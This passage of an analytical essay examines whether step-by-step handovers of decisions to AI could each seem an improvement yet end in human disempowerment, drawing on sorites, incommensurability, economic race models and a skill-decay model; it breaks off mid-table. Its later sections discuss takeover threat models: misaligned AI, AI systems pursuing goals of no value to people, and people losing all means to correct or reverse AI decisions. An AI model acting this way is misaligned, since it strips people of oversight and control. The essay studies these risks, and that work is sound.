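Like Rachels, Parfit held that the steps of a spectrum argument are supposed to make a difference, unlike those of a sorites argument. He concluded that what we know about sorites arguments is irrelevant to spectrum arguments. Thomas has two replies. The first is that the steps of the argument about "outdoes" are also supposed to make a difference, yet vagueness still defuses that argument.

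His second reply is that every spectrum argument contains a hidden sorites argument. In the delegation series, the vague phrase is "better than S0". S1 is better than S0, and by claim 2 and transitivity, if a state is better than S0, so is the state after one more handover. The description therefore stays true at every step, which is what Parfit thought a sorites argument required.

Temkin objects that spectrum arguments differ from sorites arguments. In a sorites argument about "tall", each person is shorter than the last, so it isn't surprising that we eventually reach someone who isn't tall. In a spectrum argument about improvements, each item is better than the last, so we seem to be moving away from any item that is worse than the first. Thomas replies that what matters is the number of sharp meanings on which a description applies. In the table, S3 is better than S0 in all five rows,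 S4 in four, S5 in three, S6 in two, S7 in one and S8 in none. The series therefore moves gradually from states that are better than S0 to states that aren't, even though each handover is an improvement in most rows. Temkin can insist that each handover really is an improvement, but the theory is meant to explain away that intuition.

### A large loss from a small change

In every row of the table, one handover makes things worse by 19 points, although it transfers the same share of decisions as the others. In *Sorites on What Matters*, Pummer calls this kind of pattern hypersensitivity, meaning that a slight difference in one respect makes a radical difference in another. One of his examples is someone who deserves hell instead of heaven because they uttered one more mild obscenity.

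If it is indeterminate where the large loss occurs, its location is less arbitrary, but Pummer thinks the loss itself is no more plausible. Suppose a hundred possible worlds are exactly alike in all their natural features, yet 99 are very good and one isn't good at all. This would be no easier to believe if it were indeterminate which world was the exception.

Heaps of sand don't raise this problem. Whether some grains form a heap may depend only on their number and arrangement, so "heap" and "not a heap" can be two descriptions of the same sand. Pummer thinks that "better" and "not better" describe two different ways for things to be. "Self-governing" may well be like "heap", and lawyers could settle its meaning by definition. But if a parliament wants to know whether the sixth handover would make things better, it won't help to tell them that the answer depends on how they define "better".

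Some small changes have large effects without any hypersensitivity. Taking a brick from the middle of a wall can bring the building down, but only because it makes other bricks fall. A real handover could have a similar effect by removing, say, the court that enforced every other kind of appeal. But in our series, each handover removes exactly ten points of correction power.

Hypersensitivity is hard to avoid in the pain spectrum, because rejecting Tradeoffs means that, at some point, a slightly milder pain is not worse than the pain before it, however long it lasts. It is easier to avoid in the original delegation series, because the gains are limited. Suppose again that the losses grow as correction power runs out, this time from t points at the first handover to 10t at the tenth. Suppose also that t is vague, but that every acceptable value lies between 0.95 and 1.3. The total loss is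 then at least 52 points and the total gain is 50, so S10 is worse than S0 on every acceptable value of t. The results for each handover follow.

| Handovers | Improvement? |
|---|---|
| First to third | yes, on every acceptable value |
| Fourth and fifth | on some values but not others |
| Sixth to tenth | no, on every acceptable value |

No single handover causes a sudden collapse, but half of the handovers make things worse whatever value we choose, so the claim that every handover was an improvement is now false. Anyone who already doubted that the last few were improvements should prefer this account to the one with a 20-point drop at a single handover.

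This solution doesn't work for the version with growing prosperity. If enough extra prosperity could make up for each handover, S10 would, by transitivity, be better than S0 once the society was rich enough. Someone who denies this must say that no amount of prosperity could make up for some particular handover. Handing over a tenth of all decisions may be more than a slight loss, but the same argument applies if we divide the series into thousandths.

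Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, thinks we can resist some of these arguments without appealing to vagueness or incommensurability. He discusses Parfit's premise that, for any population with good enough lives, some larger population with slightly worse lives would be better. This guarantees that there is always another step, but not that the steps ever reach lives barely worth living. Similarly, handing over a few more decisions might always be an improvement. But if the improving handovers were a tenth of all decisions, then a twentieth, then a fortieth and so on, they would never add up to more than a fifth, and the society would never get past S2. A sharp ranking of the states could count every one of these handovers as an improvement and still put S10 below S0.

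Ten equal handovers avoid this problem, which has long been compared with Zeno's paradox. But Broome's argument shows that claim 2 is much stronger than the harmless idea that some further handover is always worth making. A spectrum argument needs the premise that a finite series of improvements reaches the far end. Broome thinks this premise can seem attractive at first but isn't really defensible. Someone who applied his view to the delegation series could say that claim 2 is simply false, and that at least one particular handover was not an improvement.

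### Neither better nor worse

Parfit preferred another solution to his own puzzle about populations. He suggested that many neighbours in the series are "imprecisely equal". He seems to have meant roughly that they are incommensurable. If S5 and S6 are incommensurable, the sixth handover was not an improvement, but it did not make things worse either.

One incommensurable handover is not enough to avoid a contradiction, as Handfield showed for spectrum arguments in general. Suppose that S5 and S6 are incommensurable, that the other nine handovers are improvements, and that S0 is better than S10. Then S5 is better than S0, S0 is better than S10, and S10 is better than S6. By transitivity, S5 is better than S6, which contradicts their being incommensurable. With two such handovers the contradiction disappears. If the fourth and eighth are incommensurable, for example, the states form two chains,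 with S4 to S7 in one and all the others in the other. Each chain has a definite order, and no state in one is better or worse than any state in the other.

At least two handovers must also remain incommensurable however rich they make the society. When we can't rank two jobs, a large enough pay rise for one usually makes it better than the other. If handovers worked the same way, someone could repair the argument by adding prosperity until every handover was an improvement. *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument* describes such "persistent" incommensurability as highly atypical.

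Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, consider this kind of demand a significant drawback that earlier writers had not acknowledged. They argue that in the typical spectrum argument, where one end is radically worse than the other, incommensurability or vagueness can save transitivity only if it is radical, so neither solution avoids the drawback. The original delegation series may avoid some of it, because nobody can repair a failed handover by offering more.

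Philosophers also disagree about whether such a relation exists. Ruth Chang has proposed that two things can be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equally good. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* she compares parity with Parfit's idea of imprecise comparability. Her main argument for parity relies on a chain of small changes, each of which supposedly can't make comparable things incomparable. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that if "comparable" is vague, this is most plausibly a sorites argument. Broome, in *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, argues that incommensurability in general is really vagueness. If he is right, then when a handover seems to be between incommensurable states, it is actually vague which state is better.

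Even if parity exists, it doesn't explain why people make the same mistake every time. As Thomas points out, if S6 is merely on a par with S5, we should be no more tempted to call it better than to call it worse.

### Almost better

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, try to explain the mistake by treating incommensurability as a matter of degree. Einstein and Bach may be incommensurable as geniuses. It is easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still over Schumann, and so on down to Salieri, who was clearly a lesser genius than Einstein.

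Hájek and Rabinowicz define these degrees in terms of permissible preferences. Reasonable people can weigh considerations differently, so more than one ranking of the same options may be permissible. One option is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher. If the rankings disagree, the two are incommensurable. If almost all of them favour one option, it is "almost better", which they think we easily mistake for better.

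Unlike "better", "almost better" can form a cycle. Suppose that the three people choosing a snack in Muñoz's example have the only permissible rankings, and that two thirds counts as "almost all". Apples are then almost better than bananas, bananas than cherries, and cherries than apples. Muñoz used the same majorities to construct a cycle for "better than" itself. Hájek and Rabinowicz avoid that result by counting one option as better only if all the rankings agree. In a longer series, "almost better" can form a cycle even if "almost all" has a stricter meaning. With eleven states and ten rankings, every state can be above the previous one in nine rankings, while all ten put S0 above S10.

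We can interpret the five rows of the earlier table as permissible rankings instead of sharp meanings. Each row then represents a different reasonable view about when self-government ends. The first three handovers and the last two are improvements on every ranking. The five in the middle are only almost improvements, because each is a change for the worse on one ranking. S0 is better than S10, because it ranks higher on all five.

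The two approaches differ on which handovers in the table fail to be improvements. On the vagueness view, exactly one handover fails to be an improvement, and it makes things worse, but it is indeterminate which one. According to Hájek and Rabinowicz, five particular handovers definitely fail to be improvements, but none of them makes things worse. On both views, it is false that every handover was an improvement. Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that a vagueness theorist could use their model this way. They prefer incommensurability because they think that what is better depends on which preferences are fitting, and that reasonable people may weigh quality of life against numbers differently.

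Hájek and Rabinowicz's solution still needs a threshold within each ranking. They illustrate it with populations that listen to Bach, Strauss, the saxophonist Kenny G or the local army band, with more listeners each time. Everyone agrees that at some point music becomes muzak and no number of extra listeners can make up for the loss, but they disagree about where that point is. Hájek and Rabinowicz show that a ranking must contain such a threshold if it is transitive and has no gaps. Because of the "almost", the rankings don't have to share a threshold, but in each ranking a small change somewhere still causes a large loss, which is what Pummer found hard to believe. He considers the appeal to parity only slightly less implausible than the claim that a slight difference in intensity outweighs any difference in duration.

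### Choosing what is almost better

Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, regard degrees of incommensurability as an improvement on Parfit's proposal but argue that it has a serious drawback in population ethics. A second route to the Repugnant Conclusion repeats the two moves of the mere addition case, from A to A+ and from A+ to B, with ever larger populations. To block this route, Hájek and Rabinowicz could say that a reasonable person might reject the first move because it creates inequality.

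The numbers below are invented to show where that reply leads.

| Population | Well-being |
|---|---|
| P | 10 people at 50 |
| Q | 10 people at 60 and 10 at 90 |
| R | 20 people at 55 |

If inequality matters that much, Q may be only almost better than P. R is surely at least as good as P, because everyone in R is better off than anyone in P and R has no inequality. If Q were better than R, transitivity would make Q better than P. So Hájek and Rabinowicz would have to deny that Q is better than R, although the two populations are the same size and everyone in Q is better off than anyone in R. This is a serious problem for a theory of population ethics, but it doesn't affect the delegation series, because nobody adds people in that series.

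Arrhenius and Stefánsson also ask what we should choose when one option is almost better than another. If all permissible rankings except one favour an option, it seems plausible that we ought to choose it. But then we may face a new spectrum argument about what to choose, even if the original argument about what is better fails.

Five citizens, each with one of the five rankings in the table, could decide on each handover by majority vote. The first three handovers would pass 5 to 0, the next five 4 to 1, and the last two 5 to 0. All five citizens would then rather be back in S0, even though none of them has changed their mind and each has a transitive ranking.

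The citizens could avoid this outcome if they also voted on whether each new state was better than S0. S5 would pass that test by 3 votes to 2, but S6 would fail by the same margin, so they would stop at S5, although two of them would already think they had gone too far. If the test required all five to agree, they would stop at S3.

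## Why each handover to AI attracts, and whether it is better overall

Citizens who voted on every handover and compared each new state with S0 would stop well before S10. Few real handovers would get such a vote. A hospital, a bank or a ministry usually decides for itself what to delegate, and looks mainly at its own costs and competitors. Kulveit and colleagues explain gradual disempowerment by the incentives of such decision-makers. Their account helps explain why each handover happens, but it does not show that the handover is better all things considered.

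### How people lose influence

On this account, economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it can fund itself by taxing AI profits instead, that reason weakens, even if nobody wishes anyone harm.

Competition pushes organisations to hand work to AI, because those that keep people in jobs that AI does better fall behind those that don't. A firm can also copy a trained AI system quickly, while every new doctor or judge needs years of training. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it and employers will have less reason to pay for training, so the human alternative gets worse even before AI replaces it. People whose labour nobody needs also lose the influence that came with it, such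 as the power to stop a factory by going on strike.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add in *Position*, the conference version of the paper, that losses in one area bring losses in others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people spend and vote. For instance, voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but firms that profit from AI can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

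Each of these pressures gives somebody a good reason to delegate, but the reasons differ, and so does the sense in which the next state is "better".

### Better for whoever decides

Suppose that ten organisations delegate one after another. Each gains 6 points by delegating, but every handover takes 1 point from each of the ten, perhaps because it leaves fewer people who know how to check a decision. Each handover therefore leaves the organisation that delegates 5 points better off and the ten together 4 points worse off. The table shows how three of them fare.

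| State | Organisation 1 | Organisation 5 | Organisation 10 | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S1 | 5 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| S4 | 2 | −4 | −4 | −16 |
| S5 | 1 | 1 | −5 | −20 |
| S9 | −3 | −3 | −9 | −36 |
| S10 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −40 |

Every handover is better for the organisation that makes it, but S10 is worse than S0 for all ten. Each organisation still ranks the states transitively, because its column consists of fixed scores. Organisation 1, for example, thinks that every handover after its own made things worse. All ten handovers count as improvements only when each is judged by the organisation that makes it.

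*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives the same pattern from a model of firms that replace workers with AI, where the workers are also customers. Automating a task saves a firm s, but the worker who loses the job spends less, which reduces the sector's revenue by ℓ. With N equal firms, the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of that loss. If all tasks are equally easy to automate, each firm profits from automating whenever s is greater than ℓ/N, but the firms gain as a group only if s is greater than ℓ. The table uses s = 6, ℓ = 10 and N = 10.

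Foresight doesn't help these firms, because each one profits from automating whatever the others do. A promise to hold back wouldn't last either, since each firm would gain by breaking it. In the model, a universal basic income and a tax on profits both leave the incentive unchanged, because neither affects whether automating one more task raises a firm's profit. A tax on each automated task does work if it equals the loss to other firms. In the example of the ten organisations, that tax would be 9 points per handover. Delegating would then leave an organisation 4 points worse off overall, the same as the loss to the group.

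In the fuller version of the model, each further task is harder to automate than the last, at a rate f. Each firm then automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/f of its tasks, although (s − ℓ)/f would maximise the firms' joint profits. Suppose the wage is 1, AI does the same task for 0.3, workers who lose their jobs recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half their income in the sector. Then s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. With f at 1, seven firms each automate 65% of their tasks, when 35% would be best for them jointly. Compared with no automation, profit per task rises by about 0.06 at the lower level but by less than 0.02 at the higher one. Workers keep about 76% of their original income at the lower level and 55% at the higher one.

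These results depend on displaced workers earning less than before. If they moved into better-paid jobs, ℓ would be negative, and the firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this less likely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. Their model is about spending and doesn't include correction power, but a bank that abolishes human appeals may be in a similar position. It saves the whole cost of the appeals staff, while much of the harm from a weaker culture of explaining and reviewing decisions falls on people outside the bank.

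### Better for now

Falling investment in human skill creates a different problem, because the losses come later and may fall on the same organisation that made the saving. Suppose each handover brings a gain of 5 points in its first year, then a loss of 1 point a year for the next eight years as experienced staff retire and nobody replaces them. The handover looks good after one year, but over all nine years it produces a net loss of 3 points.

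A society that makes one handover a year will find this hard to notice. After five years it is 15 points ahead. After ten years it has completed the series and is still 6 points ahead, but another 36 points of losses are to come, which will leave it 30 points behind.

We can count consistently in two ways. If only the first year after each handover matters, every handover is an improvement and S10 is 50 points above S0. If all the years matter, every handover makes things worse and S10 is 30 points below S0. A cycle appears only if we judge each handover by its first year but compare S0 and S10 over all the years.

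*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* suggests why institutions might keep leaving out the later costs. Money and staff go to visible crises before prevention. An economist who could forecast a slow failure leaves because emergencies keep interrupting the work, and the institution then has nobody who can see what it is neglecting. In the essay's simulation, the decline in people's capacity to challenge decisions becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Formal ways to contest decisions, combined with rules that direct attention to high-impact problems, delay that point only to 25 to 35 years. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't predict any real date. Still, the mechanism is plausible, since the people who would notice the later costs are often the first to lose their jobs.

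### Better than being left behind

Competition can also make delegation the right choice even when nobody gains from it. Suppose a country starts with 100 points and its rivals begin to delegate. The country will fall to 90 if it doesn't delegate and to 95 if it does, so it delegates. In the second round its rivals delegate further, and it must choose between 85 and 90. If this continues, the country will have 50 points after ten rounds, although it chose correctly every time.

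This series contains no improvements. In the first round, the country's rivals had already changed S0, reducing its value from 100 to 90. Following them brought the country to S1, at 95, which was better than holding out but worse than the original S0. "We had to do it" may be a good defence of each handover, but it doesn't support claim 2, which compares each state with the one people lived in before.

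More capable AI can make such a race worse. In an extension of their model, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let AI raise output as well as cut costs. Each firm then expects to take customers from the others by automating more, but when all of them do so, their market shares stay the same and the only effect is further damage to demand.

The race may begin well before AI works on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that unassisted people will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams are faster or more skilled, people who work alone have to join in or lose out, even if the teams' work no longer reflects their human members' values. Usage data would be needed to show how often assistants have this effect, but a team could clearly win customers without being better for its own members.

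### Better up to a point

The early handovers may make everyone better off, even counting all later costs, and the later ones may be mistakes. Suppose that after k handovers the total gain is 5k points and the total harm is 0.7k² points. The harm might grow faster than the gain because a few remaining experts can cover for colleagues who have left, but not for a whole profession.

| State | Total gain | Total harm | Balance | Change since the state before |
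|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 5 | 0.7 | 4.3 | +4.3 |
| S2 | 10 | 2.8 | 7.2 | +2.9 |
| S3 | 15 | 6.3 | 8.7 | +1.5 |
| S4 | 20 | 11.2 | 8.8 | +0.1 |
| S5 | 25 | 17.5 | 7.5 | −1.3 |
| S6 | 30 | 25.2 | 4.8 | −2.7 |
| S7 | 35 | 34.3 | 0.7 | −4.1 |
| S8 | 40 | 44.8 | −4.8 | −5.5 |
| S9 | 45 | 56.7 | −11.7 | −6.9 |
| S10 | 50 | 70 | −20 | −8.3 |

The first four handovers help and the other six do harm, so claim 2 is false from the fifth handover on. Every state has a fixed score, so "better than" cannot form a cycle. People may still believe claim 2 because they have four good experiences to generalise from.

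Comparing each new state with S0 would not be enough to protect this society. S7 is still slightly better than S0, so this comparison would not reveal a problem until S8, four handovers after the best state. Comparing each state with the one before it would reveal the problem at S5, provided that people don't assume the fifth handover will go like the first four. A society that doesn't know which pattern it faces therefore has reason to make both comparisons.

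### What a real counterexample would need

A delegation series would threaten transitivity only if every handover, including the last, was an improvement and S10 was still worse than S0, all by the same standard. That standard would have to cover everyone affected and all later harms, and apply to the states themselves, regardless of what rivals had done in the meantime.

The most promising way to build such a case is to spread the gains across many different people while the losses fall on the same few. For example, a country without rivals might have 1,000 people living in state care. Each handover gives AI another tenth of the decisions about them, such as where they live and who may visit, and takes 10 points of correction power from each of them. The savings from each handover benefit a different million citizens by 3 points each. These figures include every later effect.

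Suppose we also accept the principle that a gain to one person can outweigh a loss to another only if the gain is at least a quarter as large as the loss. People who would save one life rather than cure any number of headaches probably accept something like this. At each handover, the gains of 3 points are large enough to count against the losses of 10, and they total 3 million points against 10,000, so each handover is an improvement. But between S0 and S10, each person in care loses 100 points, and nobody else gains more than 3. Those gains are too small to count, so S0 is better than S10.

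This is a true cycle, and it improves on the rule modelled on "ertnog" because the loss counts at every handover. The comparisons differ in whether the gains are large enough to be weighed against that loss. This difference has a moral basis, because somebody who has lost all say over their life has a complaint that a slightly lower tax bill doesn't resolve.

One weakness of the example is that the principle already ranks S0 above S2, because it disregards any gain below 5 points when someone loses 20. It is much less obvious that two handovers make things worse than that ten do. The principle also ignores what the people in care have already lost. By the tenth handover they have only a tenth of their original say, and many people would give much more weight to the losses of those who are so badly off. A fixed score for each state can include such weights, but it would put S10 below S0 only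 if the losses of the people in care counted on average more than 300 times as much as other people's gains. In that case, at least one handover would not be an improvement.

Someone who finds such a large weight absurd, but still thinks S10 is worse than S0, has some reason to accept the cycle. That reason is exactly as strong as the conviction that no number of headaches outweighs a life. Applying the argument to AI delegation instead of pain doesn't make that conviction any more secure.

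### Is the endpoint worse?

The examples so far have assumed that S10 is worse than S0. Whether a society that had delegated everything would really be worse depends partly on what its people had lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises three possibilities that Bales distinguishes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. AI systems might actively exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get desirable things (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). In S10, AI makes every important decision and nobody can contest it, so people have at least lost their role in deciding the future. They may still get most of what they want, because the decisions are excellent.

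Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks though they may become richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even their basic needs. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 10,000 units while the human share falls from 90% to 5%. People then have 500 units instead of 90, more than five times as much.

That looks like a good exchange, and it may be one for anything the economy can keep producing more of. But the supply of land and energy is limited, at least in the short run. If buyers compete for a fixed amount of land, people with 5% of the spending power can expect to get about 5% of it, however rich they have become in other ways. This is one way a relative loss could become an absolute one, and Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction.

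Matthew Barnett objected to this picture in a comment posted the day Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper online, in January 2025. He compares humanity with the aristocracy, which lost influence during the industrial revolution. The economy was growing, so individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Barnett thinks people could likewise prosper by trading with AI systems that have different goals. He adds that AI systems may have interests that matter morally, in which case we shouldn't judge the outcome only by its effects on people.

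Another commenter asked what people would have to offer if machines did almost everything better. Barnett replied that they would own land, businesses and investments, and could live off them as retired people do. But retired people rely on courts and governments run by human beings, many of whom expect to retire too. The aristocrats also lost power mainly to other people, so the number of people with a say in government rose, whereas in S10 no human has one. If the interests of AI systems count, their gains might make up for this, but that needs a separate argument. Barnett's comparison does show that a loss of relative power isn't enough to make S10 worse.

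Permanence is another reason to doubt that the tenth handover is an improvement like the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence, which can happen even while they survive and prosper. Extensive delegation alone doesn't meet this definition, because people may still be able to replace the systems or revise the arrangement. But correction power includes the power to reverse decisions, so while people in S9 still have a limited means of restoring their influence, people in S10 have none unless the AI provides one.

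### Misaligned AI or a powerful few

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that the future could go badly, but he thinks delegation itself is rarely the cause. In the scenarios he finds most convincing, either the AI is misaligned (it doesn't pursue what people want from it) or a small group of people ends up with power. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He thinks refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

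His argument covers all three areas. When wages disappear, people who own capital will still receive income from it, and they can have AI invest it for them. Because they will have money to spend, they will decide which films, news and companions succeed. The people who run the leading states and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and truthful AI could warn them if they were about to lose control.

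In the discussion below the post, Kulveit replied to Davidson that property and welfare payments depend on a state that enforces them, so people who can no longer earn a wage depend on the state more than before. Kulveit also argued that someone can keep formal authority without real power. For example, Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how they are set or spent. Another reader pointed out that the monarchy lost much of its power through civil war and revolution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. That is a fair objection to the history, but it doesn't affect Kulveit's point about formal authority.

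One of Kulveit's co-authors argued that even well-informed leaders with aligned AI might give up control. A leader could accept an offer to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which the AI may do as it likes. Those who accept gain an advantage now, which puts pressure on those who refuse. Davidson doubts that this would happen without misalignment, since the leader could leave power to an AI that represented the leader's own interests. They disagree mainly about how strongly competition would push leaders to accept. If a leader loses very little by being cautious, Davidson is probably right, but if caution means losing power next year, the offer will tempt many people.

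Davidson also tried to construct the strongest version of the view he was criticising. In it, about twenty AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, using AI systems that don't seek power but keep most of what they produce for purposes that have no value to people. Countries can't agree to stop because neither side will let the other's AI inspect its systems closely enough to verify a promise. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, goes much further. He treats disempowerment as the default outcome even if AI is aligned with its users and developers, because he expects people to keep voluntarily giving it more power.

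These two dangers affect the delegation series differently. If a few people directed all the AI, everyone else would still have no correction power, and the decisions might be excellent only from the point of view of those few. That would make claim 3 more plausible, but decisions in S10 would no longer turn out perfectly for the people they affect.

Misalignment creates a deeper difficulty, because a decision quality of 100 assumes that nothing goes wrong with the AI. We can relax this assumption by treating correction power as insurance. Suppose decisions go bad with the same probability p in every state, and people can then rescue a share of the decisions' value equal to the correction power they have left, which is all of it in S0, a tenth in S9 and none in S10. Expected decision quality is 50 in S0, 95 × (1 − 0.9p) in S9 and 100 × (1 − p) in S10. S10 is therefore worse than S0 if p is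 above one half, and the tenth handover, from S9 to S10, is an improvement only if p is below about 0.34.

No probability satisfies both conditions. The more we fear that AI decisions will go bad, the easier it is to believe that S10 is worse than S0, and the harder it is to believe that the last handovers are improvements. Someone who trusts the AI completely can easily accept the last handovers but will struggle to believe that S10 is worse than S0. Claims 2 and 3 can both seem true if we picture a reliable AI when judging the handovers and an unreliable one when judging the endpoint. To avoid this inconsistency, a defender of the cycle has to say that correction power matters for its own sake, which is the part of claim 3 that people dispute most.

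### Would people let it get that far?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating society as a passive recipient of technology. In his view, the feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe only reinforce the danger, whereas societies also resist new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and writers have recently gone on strike over the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives.

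Jedlička's criticism concerns whether a society would ever reach S10. It doesn't show that S10 would be good, or that the handovers leading to it would be improvements. He accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it opposed. He also notes that Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

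The timing of resistance therefore matters. Strikes, court cases and elections all use correction power, and they work best while people still have plenty of it. Davidson is reassured that the process is slow, because people should be able to see the problem develop and respond with the help of better AI. This is reasonable if the harm shows early, but if it appears years after the savings, people may not object until they have lost most of their power to do so.

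Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to delegate at different speeds, because their laws and institutions differ. People in a country at S6 could then look at one that had stopped at S2, instead of relying on memories of their own past. They would learn more from this than from comparing adjacent states in their own series, unless competition from the faster countries had already made life at S2 worse.

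## A mathematical model of early gains and later losses

If the harm from delegating to AI appears only after years, people may by then have lost the skills needed to work without it. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation*, show how this can happen to someone who relies more on AI whenever it does better work. Their model covers one person rather than a society, but it is exact enough to show what "better" means at each step.

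### How skill and delegation change together

The person, whom they call the learner, faces similar tasks again and again, and either does each task or gives it to AI. The model has five quantities:

- Skill, s, is the quality of the learner's own work, from 0 to 1 (perfect).
- The delegation level, p, is the probability that the learner gives a task to AI.
- AI skill, a, is the quality of the AI's work on the same scale.
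- The decay rate, Δ, measures how strongly skill fades through disuse, relative to how strongly practice builds it.
- The adaptation rate, κ, measures how quickly delegation responds to a difference in performance.

The loss on a task is the squared distance from perfect work. A learner with a skill of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6², or 0.36, and an AI with a skill of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The average loss is therefore (1 − p)(1 − s)² + p(1 − a)². Skill and delegation change over time as follows:

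rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δ·p·s]

rate of change of p = κ·p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning, which is faster when the learner practises more tasks or has more left to learn. The term Δ·p·s represents forgetting, which is faster when more tasks go to AI or the learner has more skill to lose. In the second equation, the bracket is the learner's loss minus the AI's loss, so delegation rises when the AI is better and falls when the learner is better. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep s and p between 0 and 1.

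Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5, the decay rate is 2 and the adaptation rate is 3, which are Huang and Vishnoi's default values. A learner with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30% of tasks initially learns faster (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42) than they forget (2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24). But because the AI is better, delegation also rises, and forgetting soon outpaces learning. In a numerical solution of the equations, skill peaks at about 0.43 and then falls towards zero, while delegation climbs towards 100%.

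### Two outcomes and the boundary between them

Without AI, every learner with any skill at all eventually approaches perfection. With AI there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. Between them lies a saddle point, a balance that the slightest push can upset. There the learner is exactly as good as the AI, and learning exactly offsets forgetting, which happens when

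p = (1 − a) / (1 − a + Δa).

With an AI skill of 0.5 and a decay rate of 2, the saddle point is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of one third. A learner at that point who delegates slightly more will forget faster than they learn. Their skill drops below the AI's, so they delegate even more and end up with no skill. A learner who delegates slightly less will learn faster than they forget, so their skill rises above the AI's and they delegate even less.

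The boundary between the two outcomes is a curve through the saddle point. Learners who start above it, with more delegation, end with no skill, and those who start below it end with full skill. Because the curve rises with skill, beginners can delegate the least before they end up with no skill. A learner who starts with a skill of 0.2 loses it all if they start by delegating more than about 7% of tasks. Learners with more skill can delegate more, but any who start with less than full skill will still lose it if they delegate heavily enough.

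Two learners on opposite sides of the boundary can start out almost identical and end up far apart. This isn't hypersensitivity in Pummer's sense, because the starting points themselves can be almost equally good.

Huang and Vishnoi call the low-skill outcome effectively irreversible, but this holds only while the learner keeps delegating based on present performance. A learner who stopped delegating altogether would start learning again. Starting from a skill of 0.1, they would need about 2.3 of the model's time units to get back to 0.4, and would do worse work than the AI throughout.

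Better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. Huang and Vishnoi prove that as the AI's skill rises, the boundary drops at every level of learner skill. For any learner who delegates at all and is not yet perfect, some level of AI skill would lead to the low-skill outcome. If the AI's skill is 0.9 instead of 0.5, even a learner with a skill of 0.9 has to delegate less than about 5% of tasks to avoid that outcome.

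### When the advantage runs out

Huang and Vishnoi's theorem on performance compares two learners who start at the same skill level, which is below the AI's. One delegates some tasks to the AI and the other never uses it. The theorem states that after some finite time, the learner who delegates always has the larger loss.

In the proof, one learner delegates and the other works unaided. The delegating learner practises less and so is always less skilled. The unaided learner keeps improving and eventually overtakes the AI. From then on, the delegating learner's own work and the AI's work are both worse than the unaided learner's, so any mixture of them is worse too. This holds even if the delegating learner ends up with full skill, because they reach it later.

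The advantage must therefore be gone by the time the unaided learner matches the AI. When p is zero, the first equation reduces to ds/dt = s(1 − s)². The time needed to get from a skill of 0.4 to the AI's skill a is

T = ∫ ds / [s(1 − s)²], taken from 0.4 to a,

and the integral of 1/[s(1 − s)²] is ln(s/(1 − s)) + 1/(1 − s). At 0.4 this expression is 1.26, at 0.5 it is 2, and at 0.9 it is 12.20. So T is about 0.74 time units for an AI with a skill of 0.5, and about 10.9 for one with a skill of 0.9.

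These times are upper limits, reached only by a learner who delegates everything from the start. The learner who began by delegating 30% of tasks to the weaker AI falls behind after about a quarter of a time unit. A learner who has fallen behind can also go ahead again for a while. Huang and Vishnoi find that, with the same starting point, this makes the time of the final crossing jump from about 1.5 to about 4.0 when AI skill reaches 0.78.

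Better AI thus makes delegation look good for longer while making the low-skill outcome harder to avoid. Someone who evaluated the stronger AI after ten time units could find full delegation still ahead.

### Comparing moments and comparing whole paths

A learner whose loss is smaller now may still have the larger total loss. The next table compares the total loss so far of an unaided learner who starts at 0.4 with that of learners who delegate everything from the start.

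| Time | Unaided learner's skill | Unaided learner's loss now | Total loss, unaided | Total loss, AI with skill 0.5 | Total loss, AI with skill 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
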